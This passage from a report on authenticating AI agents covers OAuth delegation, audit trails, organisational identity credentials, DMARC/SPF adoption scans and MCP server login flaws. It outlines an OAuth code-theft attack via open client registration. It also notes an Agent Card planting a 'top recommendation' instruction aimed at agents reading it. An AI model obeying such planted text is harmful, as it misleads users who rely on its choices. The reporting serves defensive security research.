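When a working group adopts a document, it takes on the work and will revise the text, perhaps heavily, whereas discussing an idea is a weaker commitment. The OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 on whether its old assumptions still suit agents, and planned more for October. However, Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group has not accepted everything it discusses.

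Software is sometimes available before the standard. The IETF's summary of identity chaining reports many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. SPIFFE, the identifier system in the WIMSE example, is also widely used, according to Kasselman and colleagues. Acme could therefore set up much of its side now. But we can't tell from Keycloak's support how many companies have switched the feature on, let alone how many accept grants from another company's server.

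### AUDIT: tracing a delegation afterwards

The result can be bad even when every token is valid, and somebody then has to find out what went wrong. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault.

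Under their design, each party records its own part:

| Who records | Type of record | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's software | Interaction record | The request for a cheap flight |
| Each agent | Action and delegation records | What it did and what it asked the next agent to do |
| The airline's service | Service record | The sale of the business-class ticket |

The parties also pass along a shared context with each request, containing a trace number, references to earlier events, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they act for. An auditor can use it to put the records in order. If the user's agent passed on "cheapest fare" and the agency's agent passed on "business class", the agency's agent probably introduced the error.

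An agent that writes its own records can falsify them, so Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the store of records from the agent. They also allow for an independent log that makes it hard to deny later that a record existed. In a simpler version, agents keep their own stores and send each other copies, which requires more trust in the companies that run the agents. The design is for use after the event and does not cover blocking a bad request as it happens.

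In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "Birds of a Feather" session, which it uses for initial discussions of a topic, with the aim of forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT did get a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. The agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the proposed working group's scope and charter. Flanagan, writing about the meeting on 1 December, mentions the session but reports no decision to form a working group. The architecture was still an individual draft in September.

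Flanagan also worries about what such records could reveal. A user might tell an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs none of that to sell a ticket. A trace that linked the user's instructions to every later action could let someone infer these details, possibly including Acme if Ana booked the flight through her Acme login.

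## Tying a key to a real person or organization

To check a signed statement from Acme, Belmar needs Acme's public key and some reason to believe the key is Acme's. Reece calls getting the key "acquisition" and tying it to the real company "binding". Software can handle acquisition by fetching the key from an address Acme publishes.

Software alone can't tie a key to a real person or organization, because anyone can create a key and attach any name to it. A fraudster can sign the sentence "this key belongs to Acme" with his own key, and the signature will be valid. Nothing in the mathematics connects the key to the real company. Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which many proposals for agents use, have the same limitation. A DID is a name that its holder derives from a public key, so the holder can prove control of it without a central registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and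 colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost.

Somebody therefore has to look at Acme's papers or meet its staff, and then vouch for the key. They often do this by issuing a verifiable credential, a signed statement about a holder that the holder can show to others. Belmar still needs a reason to trust the issuer, but it can vet a few issuers instead of every company that sends it an agent. It also has to protect its list of trusted keys, since an attacker who replaced an issuer's key could vouch for anybody. Reece would let the required evidence depend on the consequences. For example, Belmar might accept weak evidence for a refundable booking but ask for more before giving a company a month's credit.

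### Five ways to vouch for a key

| Evidence | Who checks what | What an impostor must do | Who can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Belmar checks that whoever published the key controls the domain | Register a similar name or take over Acme's domain | People and firms without a domain |
| Company register | A public office records that the company exists, and often who directs it | Quote Acme's public entry, forge papers or register a similar company | Private individuals and unregistered groups |
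| Verifiable legal entity identifier | An approved issuer checks the company's representatives and their control of its key | Pass as a representative in a live check, or recruit real ones | Private individuals and companies without an identifier |
| Bank's or platform's customer check | The provider checks a customer who opens an account | Steal, buy or borrow a checked account | People the provider rejects, and hotels outside its network |
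| Government identity wallet | A state confirms who a person is, and an app presents the proof | Take over the wallet or recruit a real person | People without an accepted state identity |

A domain name is good evidence of identity when Belmar already knows it from a contract or an old invoice, because that document links the name to the organization. If Belmar has never heard of Acme, proof of control over acme.example shows only that someone controls that name.

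A register entry shows that Acme exists, but it normally contains no key, and a fraudster can read it as easily as Belmar can. Belmar could ask for a certificate of incorporation, but Biometric Update's *AI generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity* reports that generative AI makes forged documents and synthetic company records easier to produce.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that banks almost everywhere have to identify their customers. But a bank does this for its own purposes, and Belmar may learn only that the bank accepted a payment. That doesn't help Belmar decide whether Ana may read an existing guest's records.

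With the European Union's identity wallet, Ana would hold her own credentials and decide each time what to reveal. He et al. see three problems with using it for agents. An agent may make thousands of decisions, too many for her to approve one by one. She can refuse to reveal anything, which makes accountability voluntary. And if she is unwilling or unavailable, the wallet gives a legal authority no built-in way to identify her. The wallet's proof of her identity also wouldn't show Belmar that she works for Acme.

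### How a company gets a verifiable identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that points to public information about an organization and its owners. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. More than 3.4 million entities have an LEI, according to *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* by GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026). Anyone can copy the code, so it proves little by itself. GLEIF therefore designed the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a credential that ties the code to a key.

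GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure. For Acme it would go roughly like this:

1. An approved issuer checks that an Acme representative has authority to sign for the company, and checks that person's identity.
2. The representative appoints the people who will control Acme's credential, ideally at least three.
3. Each of them proves their identity, either under a US government standard or with an accepted national digital identity, such as Singapore's SingPass or India's Aadhaar.
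4. In a live video meeting, the issuer confirms each person's identity and sends a challenge that is unique to the meeting. They sign it with their private keys.
5. Two members of the issuer's staff sign the credential, and Acme's representatives sign to accept it.

In the step 4 meeting, the people whose papers the issuer checked show that they control the key, which ties the key to them. GLEIF bans video filters and avatars in the meeting, but the ban works only if the issuer can spot them. If Acme has appointed two or more representatives, at least two must sign, so one dishonest employee can't act alone. A company with a single employee needs only one signature.

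A fraudster could also set up a real company and get a genuine credential for it. GLEIF states that a valid vLEI doesn't show that its holder is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. But the holder accepts liability if its representatives misuse the credential, so Belmar would have a specific company to pursue.

The credential also depends on its issuer's good standing. If GLEIF revokes an issuer's own credential, the company credentials from that issuer become invalid after a 90-day grace period. Acme would then need a new issuer even if it had done nothing wrong.

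Private individuals can't get an LEI, according to Biometric Update's *ISO debuts standard for legal entity organizational roles through digital ID*, so Ana couldn't use one to book her own holiday. Companies can, but it's unclear whether enough hotels and customers will adopt the vLEI. GLEIF has tested a prototype with the Bank for International Settlements, commercial banks and financial technology firms, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*.

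### Ana's right to sign for Acme

Even if Belmar knows Acme's key and has good evidence that Ana works there, Ana may have no right to spend the company's money. Kech similarly points out that a hardware key can prove that an agent runs on a particular machine, but not that the person who authorized the agent holds a role with the necessary authority.

GLEIF also has credentials for roles, which its *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) divides into official and functional ones. An official role, such as director, needs outside evidence. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), the issuer first looks for the person's name and role in an official public source, such as a certified document it gets directly from a business register. If that fails, Acme can supply papers such as notarized articles or board minutes. The issuer may not rely on uncertified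 copies or a web page that only Acme has pointed to. If no acceptable evidence exists, Acme can authorize a functional role credential instead.

Ana would probably need the functional kind, because registers don't usually list sales staff. Her credential would then depend on Acme's word. Acme would have to pay, so once Belmar knows Acme's key, a signed statement from Acme that Ana may book is the evidence Belmar wants. Outside evidence matters more for the directors, because somebody has to establish who can speak for Acme.

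But even a verified job title contains no spending limit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe how a company could publish one. They are executives of ChainIT, and the paper sets out the company's own design. ChainIT keeps an organization's identity separate from a versioned record of who may act for it. Acme's entry for Ana could look like this:

```
Acme authority record, version 12
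  person:    Ana
  role:      sales staff
  purpose:   business travel
  limits:    €200 a night, €900 a trip
  valid:     1 January to 31 December
  approval:  a manager, above either limit
```

Acme can issue an extract of the record that shows only Ana's authority to book hotels, since Belmar doesn't need the rest. If Ana then authorizes Orbit's agent, another entry records the narrower grant, including the agent, the permitted sellers, the limits and whether the agent may delegate further.

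When Acme lowers Ana's limit, the system adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged, so an auditor can later see what she was allowed to do on the day of a disputed booking. An old extract remains a true record of what Acme once granted, but Belmar has to check that the authority is still current. Belmar can use a recent stored status for a low-risk purchase, but a high-risk purchase can require a live check.

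Blackburn and colleagues also address the problem of two agents spending the same money. With separate delegation chains, two sub-agents could both spend the last €450 of Ana's budget. Their system prevents this by setting the money aside before it issues a single-use permission for one exact transaction. This works only if every payment passes through a service that enforces the reservation. The paper illustrates the design with a scenario, which can't show whether banks and hotels would accept it.

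### How identifiers let services link a person's activities

Evidence about Ana can also help others track her. Flanagan gives several reasons for identifying an agent: to settle liability, to serve the agent better, to keep out malicious requests and to protect business models that agents threaten. Each purpose requires different information. A website that only offers agents a faster way to read its prices doesn't need to know whom they act for. Belmar can sometimes check that a request is authorized without learning who authorized it.

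Flanagan worries most about identifiers that work across services. Suppose Orbit's agent gives the same customer number for Ana at Belmar, at a clinic and on a job site. The three services, or a data broker with access to all three, could compare the records and tell that one person booked a hotel near the clinic and is looking for a new job. Browser tracking already permits similar inferences, but an agent's requests can reveal more, as in Flanagan's example of the flight to a job interview.

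Orbit could instead give her a different pseudonym at each service. It could compute them with a keyed hash, the tool that macaroons use:

```
at Belmar:      HMAC(K, "Ana, belmar.example")
at the clinic:  HMAC(K, "Ana, clinic.example")
```

Belmar sees the same value every time, so it can recognize Ana as a returning guest or refuse her if she has left a bill unpaid. It can't match her value to the clinic's without the secret key K, but Orbit holds K and can match them. If Ana gives both services her real name or the same card number, they can still link the two values to each other.

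Selective disclosure deals with what a credential reveals. Suppose Acme issues Ana a credential with her name, birth date, department and employer. One common method works as follows:

1. Acme adds a random value to each item, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes.
2. Ana's wallet sends Belmar the signed list, the item "employer: Acme" and that item's random value.
3. Belmar hashes the item with the random value and finds the result in the list.

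Belmar now knows that Acme signed the statement about Ana's employer, but it sees only hashes of the other items. The random values prevent it from finding her birth date by hashing every possible day. However, the signed list is unique, so if Ana also shows it at the clinic, the two services can match it. To prevent this, her wallet needs a fresh copy of the credential for each service or a more complex kind of signature.

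Some tools for agents already let a service choose which information to request. The identity company Proof has launched x401, a protocol that lets a service ask who authorized an agent. The service can also verify attributes such as age or organizational affiliation, according to Biometric Update's *Age of agentics prompts flurry of tools for governance accountability*. For example, a hotel that offers a discount to Acme's staff needs to verify only the affiliation.

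### China's split between two agencies

He and colleagues describe a Chinese system in which an agent has a verified owner whose name no business can see. They work for the company that developed it and for institutions that take part in it. If Ana lived in China and ran her own agent, the system would work like this:

1. Ana proves her identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, including a face check.
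2. The ministry's service gives the State Information Center (SIC), another government body, a reference number for her but not her name. Any other organization would get a different number for her.
3. Her agent creates a key pair. The SIC registers the public key and issues a credential which confirms that the agent has a verified owner.
4. When the agent contacts a hotel that requires accountability, it creates a new proof from the credential. The hotel checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

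The information ends up in separate places:

| Holder | Ana's name | Her reference number | Her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel | No | No | Yes |

To trace a fraudulent booking, a legal authority first requires the SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then requires the ministry to match it to a name. A thief who broke into only one of the two databases couldn't connect Ana to her agent. For companies, the system uses China's organization register instead of the ministry, and He and colleagues treat privacy as less critical for them because company identities are mostly public.

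The separation depends on rules and institutions, not cryptography. Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both bodies, and no technical control would stop an improper request. The system doesn't notify the person traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to review a complete trace. He and colleagues concede that requiring several parties to each contribute a cryptographic key would resist abuse better. They chose the split because the ministry's service already returns anonymous references, and a cryptographic scheme would have meant rebuilding national infrastructure.

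The design also solves only part of Flanagan's problem. The separate reference numbers stop government-linked registries from matching their records on Ana, but hotels and clinics see the agent's public address instead. That address is the same everywhere, so they can still link everything that one agent does. If the agent books appointments for a single household, the pattern may reveal its owner. The SIC can also link all of Ana's agents to each other, though not to her name.

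A fraudster can pay or coerce someone else to pass the face check. That person can then register any number of agents, and a trace will lead to them instead of the fraudster. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced.

Registration was voluntary when they wrote in July 2026, and they planned a public launch for the third quarter. Their paper contains no data on use. A separate Chinese scheme gives each agent a unique, traceable code. Its guidance documents, GB/Z 185-2026, were announced on 26 June, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The first batch contained more than 2,000 codes, according to a Chinese news report, 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

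### Naming the person or only the operator

The case for identification is strongest when an agent has caused harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law must establish which AI acted before it can hold anyone accountable, which is difficult because AIs can copy, split and merge. He et al. add that a victim needs someone to sue. Watching an agent closely, giving it a bad rating or restricting its permissions may prevent later harm, but none of these compensates the victim for damage already done.

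However, the defendant can be someone other than the person who gave the instruction. If Orbit accepts responsibility for its agents, Belmar can claim against Orbit, and a court can order Orbit to reveal which customer was involved. Belmar then never stores Ana's identity, so it can't leak that information. Belmar can still exclude a customer who cheats if Orbit gives each customer a stable pseudonym, but this helps only if Orbit stops that customer from opening a new account.

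This arrangement moves the privacy problem to Orbit, which may see Ana's dealings with every service she uses. It also gives Belmar little protection if Orbit is a shell company without money, or is based in a country whose courts Belmar can't easily use. If Ana runs the agent on her own laptop, she is the operator, so naming the operator identifies her.

He and colleagues would decide whether to hide people's names from businesses by asking whether businesses or the state pose the greater threat to the person. They think hiding names makes sense where courts effectively limit the state's power to trace people, and they advise against a system like theirs where courts don't. They decline to judge whether China's courts do. They also expect countries with strong courts to refuse trace requests from countries without them, so a hotel abroad may be unable to find the owner of an agent registered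 in China.

Belmar has little need for Ana's name in most of what her agent does there. The agent can search for prices without identifying anyone, and a prepaid room requires a valid payment and somebody to hold responsible. To invoice Acme, Belmar needs Acme's identity and proof that Acme authorized the booking. Acme's name is already public, and the proof could refer to "an authorized employee". Belmar has good reason to ask who Ana is when the agent requests something that belongs to her, such as her record of past stays, though a login to her existing guest account may be enough. The hotel may still have to ask for a guest's name at check-in, but the agent doesn't have to give that name to every site where it compares prices.

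## Internet scans: how many mail domains and agent services authenticate

Belmar can run the checks in these protocols only if other organizations have published the records and keys it needs. Researchers measure how many have done so with scans, in which a program sends the same query to thousands or millions of domains and counts the answers.

To stop mail that forges acme.example, Acme has to publish a record and set a policy of `quarantine` or `reject`, and Belmar's mail server has to run the check and act on the result. Anyone can count records and policies like Acme's because they are in the public DNS, but a DNS scan can't detect Belmar's check because it happens inside Belmar's server.

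### SPF records on 12.8 million domains

Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, queried 12,823,598 domains from Tranco, a research ranking of popular websites, between January and May 2023. Of these domains, 56.5% had an SPF record, which lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and 13.6% had a DMARC record. Among the top million, 60.2% had SPF and 22.6% had DMARC.

An SPF record can exist and still not work. The scan found errors on 211,018 domains, or 2.9% of those with SPF:

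| Error | Domains |
|---|---|
| The record refers to another domain's SPF record, which the scanner couldn't find | 90,697 |
| Too many DNS lookups | 49,421 |
| Syntax error, such as `ipv4` instead of `ip4` | 38,296 |
| The record includes itself, directly or through others | 19,356 |
| Invalid IP address | 7,882 |
| Too many lookups that return nothing | 5,308 |
| Redirects that go in a circle | 58 |

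Some of these errors are dangerous. In 36,743 cases, the record referred to a domain that didn't exist. An attacker could register that domain and publish a list of servers there, and receivers would then accept those servers as authorized senders for the original domain. Other domain owners had followed bad instructions. The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needs 14 lookups, although the standard allows ten.

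A more common problem is that valid records permit too many addresses. Of the domains with SPF, 34.7% let more than 100,000 IP addresses send mail in their name, while about a third permitted fewer than 20. Nearly all the very large address counts came from including a provider's record. Microsoft's record permitted 491,520 addresses and Google's 328,960, whereas the Japanese host Xserver's permitted 15. Thirty-nine domains explicitly permitted every IPv4 address.

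A long list of permitted addresses is harmful only if a stranger can send from one of them. To test this, Czybik and colleagues rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30 in total. They sent themselves mail in the names of domains whose SPF records permitted those companies' servers. This worked at four of the companies, for 26,095 domains, including those of banks and political parties. A forger could put the same domain in the From line, so the message would pass DMARC as well.

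The number of permitted addresses was a poor guide to the danger. One host's record listed only 514 addresses, but its servers let the researchers send as 713 domains, while another host's record listed 672 and they couldn't send as anyone else. The danger probably depended on how well each host kept its customers apart, though five companies are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

The team also sent 111,951 emails to owners of faulty records. Two weeks later, the number of errors had fallen by 3.3%. The emails may have had very little effect, because the errors they covered fell by 3.6%, while errors from missing included records, which the team sent no emails about, fell by 2.9%. The 2.9% figure comes from subtracting the other errors from the team's totals.

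### DMARC policies in 2026

Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) provides the newest three-way count of policies, from a scan of very popular domains on 13 August 2026. Of 57,691 domains with a DMARC record, 35.6% asked receivers to reject failing mail, 28.4% asked them to quarantine it, and 36.0% had the policy `none`. Palisade's chief executive, Chenard, reports in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* that 58.1% of domains scanned the next day had a DMARC record. About 37% of popular domains therefore asked receivers to reject or quarantine failing mail.

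The result depends heavily on the sample. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analyzed the top million domains. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million. A comparison of studies in DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* adds a scan of 73.3 million domains by the security company Red Sift. In this table, "enforcing" means that the owner's policy is `quarantine` or `reject`:

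| Scan | Date | Domains | With DMARC | Enforcing, of all domains | Enforcing, of those with DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 37.2% | 64.0% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | 1 million | 45.8% | 21.5% | 46.9% |
| EasyDMARC | Early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| DMARCguard | February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42.0% |
| Red Sift | December 2025 | 73.3 million | 14.9% | 2.5% (`reject` only) | Not given |

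Owners of popular domains are more likely to publish a record, so the shares mostly fall as the sample grows. The exception is EasyDMARC, which found a higher share than Berezin in a larger sample. The two must differ in their lists or methods, so small gaps between such scans mean little. Most of the scans come from companies that sell email security, but the records are public, so others can repeat the counts.

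Valimail's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) and DMARCguard both report 42% DMARC enforcement, but they measure it over different sets of domains. Valimail's figure is a share of all the domains it tracks. DMARCguard's is a share of domains with DMARC, and corresponds to only 12.8% of all domains in its sample.

Many `none` records do almost nothing. Berezin found 58,064 domains with the record `v=DMARC1; p=none;` and another 32,682 with the same text minus the last semicolon. Neither version gives an address for reports, so the owners can't use the record to find out who is sending in their name. The share of DMARC domains with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July count. This could happen without anyone weakening a policy, since owners new to DMARC usually start with `none`, which lowers the share.

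Counting only a domain's main policy can also overstate protection. An owner can set `reject` for the domain itself and `none` for its subdomains, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026). A forger can then send mail from an invented subdomain such as refunds.acme.example.

DMARC has spread quickly. In the series that Czybik and colleagues collected for the top million domains, it grew from 0.5% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2018 and 22.6% in 2023, and Berezin's newer count is twice the 2023 figure. SPF was already at 36.7% in 2014 but has hardly grown since 2023, from 60.2% to about 62%. The lists of domains changed between scans, so only the broad trend is reliable. Outside the popular web, mail authentication was rare until recently. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, scanned 247 million domain names in 2021 and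 found no DMARC record on 97% of them.

### Why DKIM is hard to count

SPF and DMARC records have fixed places in the DNS, so a scanner can look them up using only the domain name, acme.example. A DKIM key is stored under a selector that the domain's owner chooses, and DNS has no standard query for listing a domain's selectors. A scanner would therefore have to guess Acme's selector, `march`. Trying the default names that large providers use will find some keys, but Acme may have a key under a name the scanner didn't try. Even if the scanner finds a key, Acme may have stopped using it or may sign only its newsletters.

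As Länge and colleagues note, if a message from acme.example reaches Belmar's mail server without a DKIM signature, the server can't determine whether Acme doesn't use DKIM or the message is forged.

A company that handles a lot of mail can measure what share of the messages it receives are signed. This share can be high even if few domains authenticate, because large senders produce so much of the mail. Cloudflare, whose large network filters web and mail traffic, reported a pass rate of 88.99% for early 2026, according to DMARCguard's comparison. Spammers who set up authentication for their own domains also raise this rate.

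### Remote MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. If Belmar ran an MCP server, it could offer tools for searching rooms and changing bookings, and any agent that supports MCP could use them. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. A remote server receives requests over the internet, and its operator is a relying party because it has to decide whom to let in.

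For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for remote MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines on the internet. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

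| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anybody who can reach a server in the first row can use its tools. This isn't always a mistake, since Belmar wouldn't need a login for a tool that only shows room prices. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one company had accidentally exposed an internal server with its customer database. Any visitor could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

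The original MCP specification did not require authentication. The designers added OAuth in March 2025, so some operators may have built their servers before there was a standard method.

The 7,973 servers probably represent fewer than 7,973 separate services, because Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates only when both the address and port were identical. When they later looked closely at 1,118 of the servers, they found that 387 were redundant, for example because one service ran on several machines.

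### How the researchers chose 119 servers

To find flaws in the login process, the researchers had to go through it on each server. They started with the servers that use OAuth and narrowed them down:

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertise dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Remove duplicates | 731 |
| Remove servers that turned out to need no authentication | 699 |
| Remove servers that the team couldn't test | 126 |
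| Remove servers that never asked the user to do anything | 119 |

Dynamic registration lets an unknown agent get a client identifier automatically. The researchers chose servers that offer it because they would have had to register by hand at each of the others. Of the 573 servers they couldn't test, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 didn't actually support registration.

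The final group of 119 servers is only about 5% of the OAuth servers and isn't a random sample. Every server in it offers dynamic registration, so the test can't show how common registration flaws are elsewhere. Removing the 316 servers with strict access controls probably excluded some of the better-protected ones. The paper therefore limits its percentages to the 119 servers.

### The flaws in the 119 servers

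All 119 servers had at least one of the nine flaws the researchers looked for:

| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
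| The agent's login uses PKCE, but the server's own login to another service doesn't | 12 |
| An attacker can change a return address hidden inside another value | 7 |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that links a reply to its login request is missing or predictable | 3 |

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

Suppose Belmar's server has the most common flaw. A fraudster could get into Ana's account like this:

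1. He registers a client called "Orbit Travel" at Belmar, with a return address at crook.example.
2. He sends Ana a link to Belmar's genuine login page.
3. Ana logs in and approves the request.
4. Belmar sends the authorization code to crook.example.
5. The fraudster exchanges the code for a token that gives access to Ana's account.

Belmar's software does nothing unusual. A hotel that accepts unknown agents usually has to accept unknown return addresses too, so it is debatable whether open registration is a flaw by itself. It becomes much more dangerous if the consent page doesn't tell Ana where the code will go. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers restrict return addresses, always show them to the user, and replace dynamic registration with metadata documents, which tie a client to a web address.

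PKCE stops a thief who intercepts only the authorization code from using it. The agent invents a secret, sends a hash of it when the login starts, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code. PKCE doesn't help against the fraudster above, because he began the login himself and knows the secret. It would help Ana if he had tampered with a login that Orbit's agent began.

Flaws can also combine, as they did in one server for editing documents in an online workspace, which accepted a changed return address and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could therefore redirect the code and exchange it without knowing any secret. The researchers tested with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

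Of the 119 servers, 81 also log in to another service on the user's behalf. The user then goes through two linked logins, and the server has to record which agent started the first. Seven servers put the agent's return address in an unprotected value that passes through the user's browser. An attacker could replace that address with their own, and the server would then send them the authorization code.

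These weaknesses aren't unique to agents. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers in which 97 had no defense against at least one known threat, so finding a flaw in every server is less surprising than it sounds. Some of the flaws are serious, though. The team's reports led to nine entries in the public CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities, seven of which concern open registration.

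### Agent Cards

Before Orbit's agent can ask Belmar's agent for a room, it has to find out what Belmar's agent does and how to contact it. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents. In A2A, an agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file that its operator can publish at a fixed web address. Part of Belmar's card could look like this:

```
https://belmar.example/.well-known/agent-card.json

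{
  "name":            "Belmar booking agent",
  "description":     "Finds and books rooms at Hotel Belmar",
  "version":         "2.1",
  "skills":          [ ... ],
  "securitySchemes": { ... },
  "signatures":      [ ... ]
}
```

The name, description, version and skills are among the eight required fields. `securitySchemes`, which lists the ways a caller can authenticate, and `signatures` are optional. If Orbit downloads the card from belmar.example over an encrypted connection, it knows which domain the card came from. A signature is more useful when Orbit gets a copy from somewhere else, such as a directory of agents. Either way, the card helps Orbit identify Belmar's agent but doesn't help Belmar find out whom Orbit's agent works for.

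Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, fewer than one for every 100,000 domains. They don't report how many of the 310 had signatures. The probe covered registered domains, so it could miss a card at a subdomain such as agents.belmar.example. It would also miss agents whose operators share cards only through a private directory.

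Two annotators read all 310 cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card, for an agent called Einstein, contained a statement to other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. A language model that reads the card while choosing an agent might follow that instruction. A signature wouldn't prevent this, because it shows who published a card, not whether its contents are true.

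In April 2026, Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains for similar files and also found very few. The scan left out sites such as ad servers that agents have no reason to use. Jesus and Morrison report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that fewer than 15 sites had either an MCP Server Card, which describes an MCP server, or an API Catalog, which lists a site's interfaces for programs. Yet Zhou and colleagues found thousands of live MCP servers. Many operators evidently run a server without publishing a description of it, so counts of cards are a poor measure of how many agent services exist.

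### Signed requests and false names

An operator that signs its agents' requests with Web Bot Auth publishes its keys at a fixed address, and Cloudflare's scan looks for those too. But most websites only receive requests, so they don't need to publish keys. Belmar, for example, can check Orbit's signatures without a key directory of its own. It would therefore be unsurprising if only a low share of all websites published keys. The share of agent operators that sign would be more useful, but nobody has a complete list of operators. Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare's Agent Readiness Score* describes adoption as almost zero outside Cloudflare's own properties, but gives no measurement.

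Network operators can count agent requests as they arrive. Cloudflare has a category for "signed agents", defined in *The age of agents* as agents that mostly follow an end user's directions and whose signatures Cloudflare has checked. Public traffic figures, however, usually group requests by the agent's name. OpenAI's share of all bot traffic on Cloudflare's network rose from 4.7% in September 2026 to 12.0% in November, mostly because of "ChatGPT agent", according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). A year earlier, Akamai's *How OpenAI Became the Majority Player* had called that agent's traffic small and stable. These figures don't show how many of the agent's requests had a valid signature. There seems to be no good public estimate of the signed share across all agents.

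False names are easier to measure, because some companies publish the network addresses their agents use. If a request claims to come from one of these agents but arrives from a different address, the claim is probably false. Several companies that protect websites against bots have counted such requests:

| Who measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | 2025 | 5.7% of requests under an AI crawler's name were false |
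| DataDome | Early 2026 | 16.4 million false requests as Meta-externalagent and 7.9 million as ChatGPT-User |
| DataDome | Early 2026 | Nearly 2.4% of requests as PerplexityBot were false |

HUMAN Security counted a request from a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, as genuine only if both the name and the network address matched. By that test, about one request in 18 was false. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* gives 2.4% as the highest rate of false requests for any agent in its data, which is less than half of HUMAN Security's average. The two companies have different customers and studied different periods, so it isn't clear whether false names have become less common.

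DataDome's network recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome Report Finds Most Organizations Flying Blind as Agentic Traffic Surges*. The false requests under the two names number in the millions, which is well under 1% of that total. Even a small share can matter to a site that lets in anyone who gives the right name.

In a few cases, the name alone proves that a request is fake. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* reports 263,849 visits under the name Google-Extended. Website owners write that name in a settings file to keep Google from using their pages for AI training, but no Google crawler sends it, so all of those visits were fake. The scanners in the title used the name of Anthropic's crawler while searching websites for files that contain passwords and keys.

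All these figures count requests, not attackers, and one person with a fast program could produce millions of requests. They also leave out agents that pose as ordinary browsers instead of claiming to be a known agent. A request that really came from ChatGPT-User would count as genuine even if the person behind it had falsely entered Ana's name.

### What mail and agent scans can compare

In Chenard's scan, 41.9% of popular domains had no DMARC record, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues, 40.55% of MCP servers had no authentication. The percentages are close but measure different failures. The owner of a domain without DMARC hasn't told receivers how to handle forged mail, while the operator of an MCP server without authentication lets anyone connect. The samples also differ, since Chenard's consists of popular websites and the other includes any machine that two search engines found.

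Scanners can see different parts of the process in each case:

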